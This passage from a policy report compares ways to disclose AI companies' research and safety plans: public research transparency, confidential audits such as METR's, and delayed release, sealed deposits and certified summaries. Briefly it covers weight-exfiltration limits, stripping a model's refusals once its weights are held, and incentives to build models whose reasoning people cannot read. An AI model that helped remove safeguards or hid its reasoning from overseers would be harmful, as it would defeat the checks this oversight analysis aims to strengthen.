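| Total research transparency | Anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site; the public gets redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |
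| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because there is none | None |

The group calls these percentages very rough and notes that its members are not security experts. If the percentages are about right, filtered transparency protects fewer secrets than one might expect, because researchers still remember what they learned when they leave work.

Under total research transparency, a company would still keep some things secret, mainly its models' weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Some training data and settings would also stay in a locked database that no human, not even the company's own researchers, could view directly, and customers' data would stay private. Almost everything else would be open to anyone who asked, including code, experimental results and the written reasoning of the AI agents doing research. Members of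 the public could also buy computing time at the research sites and run experiments on unfinished models.

To stop someone from smuggling out the weights among these requests, the sites would limit total outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, copying a ten-terabyte model would take almost four months, even if nobody else used the connection. All outgoing data would also go into a public record.

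### Why its supporters think partial disclosure is inadequate

A METR employee who worked on the review of four companies describes its practical limits on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to argue about risk, then justify each question by its link to misalignment. It could ask whether a model used a particular design, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained it. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could.

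The AI Futures Project also argues that if only a few officials can see the evidence, the best-informed experts they can consult work for the companies they are regulating. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could challenge a weak safety argument, and courts and voters could judge whether the regulator had treated companies fairly.

Its third argument is that disclosure would weaken companies' incentive to develop AI models that don't reason in text people can read. Many researchers want to preserve readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore designs without it, in case a rival does so first. A company would gain little from such a design if everyone could copy it immediately. Confidential audits wouldn't remove the incentive, because rivals still couldn't copy the design.

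### Theft, misuse and China

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, argued that the forced publication of algorithms is a bad idea for commercial and intellectual property reasons, and that it would discourage further innovation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that it would discourage innovation but treats this as an advantage, because the plan aims to slow the discovery of new algorithms. That reply will persuade only people who already want a slowdown.

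A related objection is that a secret project could use the published research. Under the plan, there would be fewer new methods to steal, and progress would come mainly from more computing power, because inspectors can count chips but can't remove knowledge that people already have.

Publishing code but not weights is meant to limit misuse. Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals of dangerous requests with far less computing power than it takes to train a new model from published code. But keeping the weights secret also makes the model harder to check. In the discussion below the response to Krier, one reader would have preferred to inspect the weights, because more of the existing techniques for examining a model depend on them. One of the plan's authors then conceded that most of the training data would be withheld too, so the public could not fully check what a model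 had learned from.

The objection about foreign competitors seems the most serious. The METR employee, who supports the idea, admits that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese state is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent auditing or to telling the truth about work linked to its military. Under the plan, each country would inspect how the other uses its computing power instead of relying on trust, but inspectors can only check the sites they know about. A country that hid a site would benefit from everything the other published.

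*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that the AI Futures Project's plan has no procedure for making decisions, so the two countries would see each other's research in great detail without having agreed how to decide what to forbid. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might avoid research likely to make their models look bad if they could not keep the results private.

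Total research transparency makes most sense as part of a deal that also limits how fast everyone develops AI. If a single country adopted it alone, its developers would give their methods to competitors who were still racing. One of the plan's authors told a sceptical reader that the rest of the plan could work with less transparency, and the METR employee expects that something more limited, based on outside auditing, is more likely. The complaint about narrow questions also applies to those limited versions, but a law could let reviewers ask open questions without making the answers public.

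### Delayed release, sealed deposit and certified summaries

Under **delayed release**, a developer publishes the full plan after a fixed period. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Delay works well against copying and racing, because secrets and timetables go out of date. If a secret loses half its value every six months, the developer loses only a quarter as much by publishing it a year later. Delay works badly for findings that stay dangerous and for safeguards still in use.

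Delaying publication means that readers learn about a decision after the company has carried it out. Peter Wildeford told Transformer that the public should hear about new capabilities closer to when companies notice them, so that people can prepare. A delay longer than the time limit for lawsuits would also protect the company from legal claims, but people with a good claim might discover it too late to sue. Musk lost his case because he sued too late.

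With a **sealed deposit**, the developer gives the full text to a custodian, such as a court or a national archive, on the day it adopts the plan. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but changes with any edit. The custodian opens the file on a set date, or earlier if a pre-specified event occurs, such as a serious accident. Readers can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has rewritten the plan.

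Deposits could have settled two questions that the public record leaves open. If OpenAI had deposited a page in July 2023 stating how much computing power it had secured and what would count towards its 20% pledge, the team and the company could no longer disagree about what it had promised. If Anthropic had deposited its training schedule on the day it sold its shares, investors could eventually learn whether it was already planning the November delay.

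A deposited plan gives rivals nothing until it is opened, but it also gives no one any warning. The custodian also becomes a target for thieves. To reduce that risk, the company could encrypt the file and divide the key among three institutions so that any two could open it together. The fingerprint does not prove that managers followed the deposited plan, since a company could deposit a respectable version and work from another.

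For a **certified summary**, the developer writes a short public version of the plan, and an outside reviewer reads the full plan and confirms that the summary is accurate and omits nothing important. METR's judgements on Anthropic's redactions come close to this. Of these designs, only a certified summary can inform the public before a decision takes effect without releasing the full text. Its value depends on the reviewer, who should therefore also state what the company refused to show.

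| Cost | Delayed release | Sealed deposit | Certified summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy methods | Falls with time | None until opening | Low if the summary is general |
| Attackers and models learn about safeguards | Falls only if the company changes its safeguards | None until opening, unless thieves reach the custodian | Low |
| Rivals speed up | Mostly gone by publication | None until opening | Some, because even a summary can reveal the pace |
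| Candid estimates lead to lawsuits | Remains, unless the delay outlasts the time limit | Remains, since a court could order the file opened | Slightly lower, though a court could demand the reviewer's notes |
| Dangerous findings spread | Remains if the danger outlasts the delay | None until opening, and the custodian could hold pages back | Low |

None of the three measures does much about lawsuits, which need a legal remedy such as protection for good-faith estimates. For the other problems, a certified summary and a sealed deposit work better together than separately. A developer could publish the summary and deposit the full plan under a two-year seal on the same day. When the custodian opened the file, the reviewer could ask to withhold any passage that was still dangerous, but would have to give a reason. Anyone could then compare the rest with the summary. Reviewers who expected this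 comparison would have a reason to be strict even if they lost the company's goodwill.
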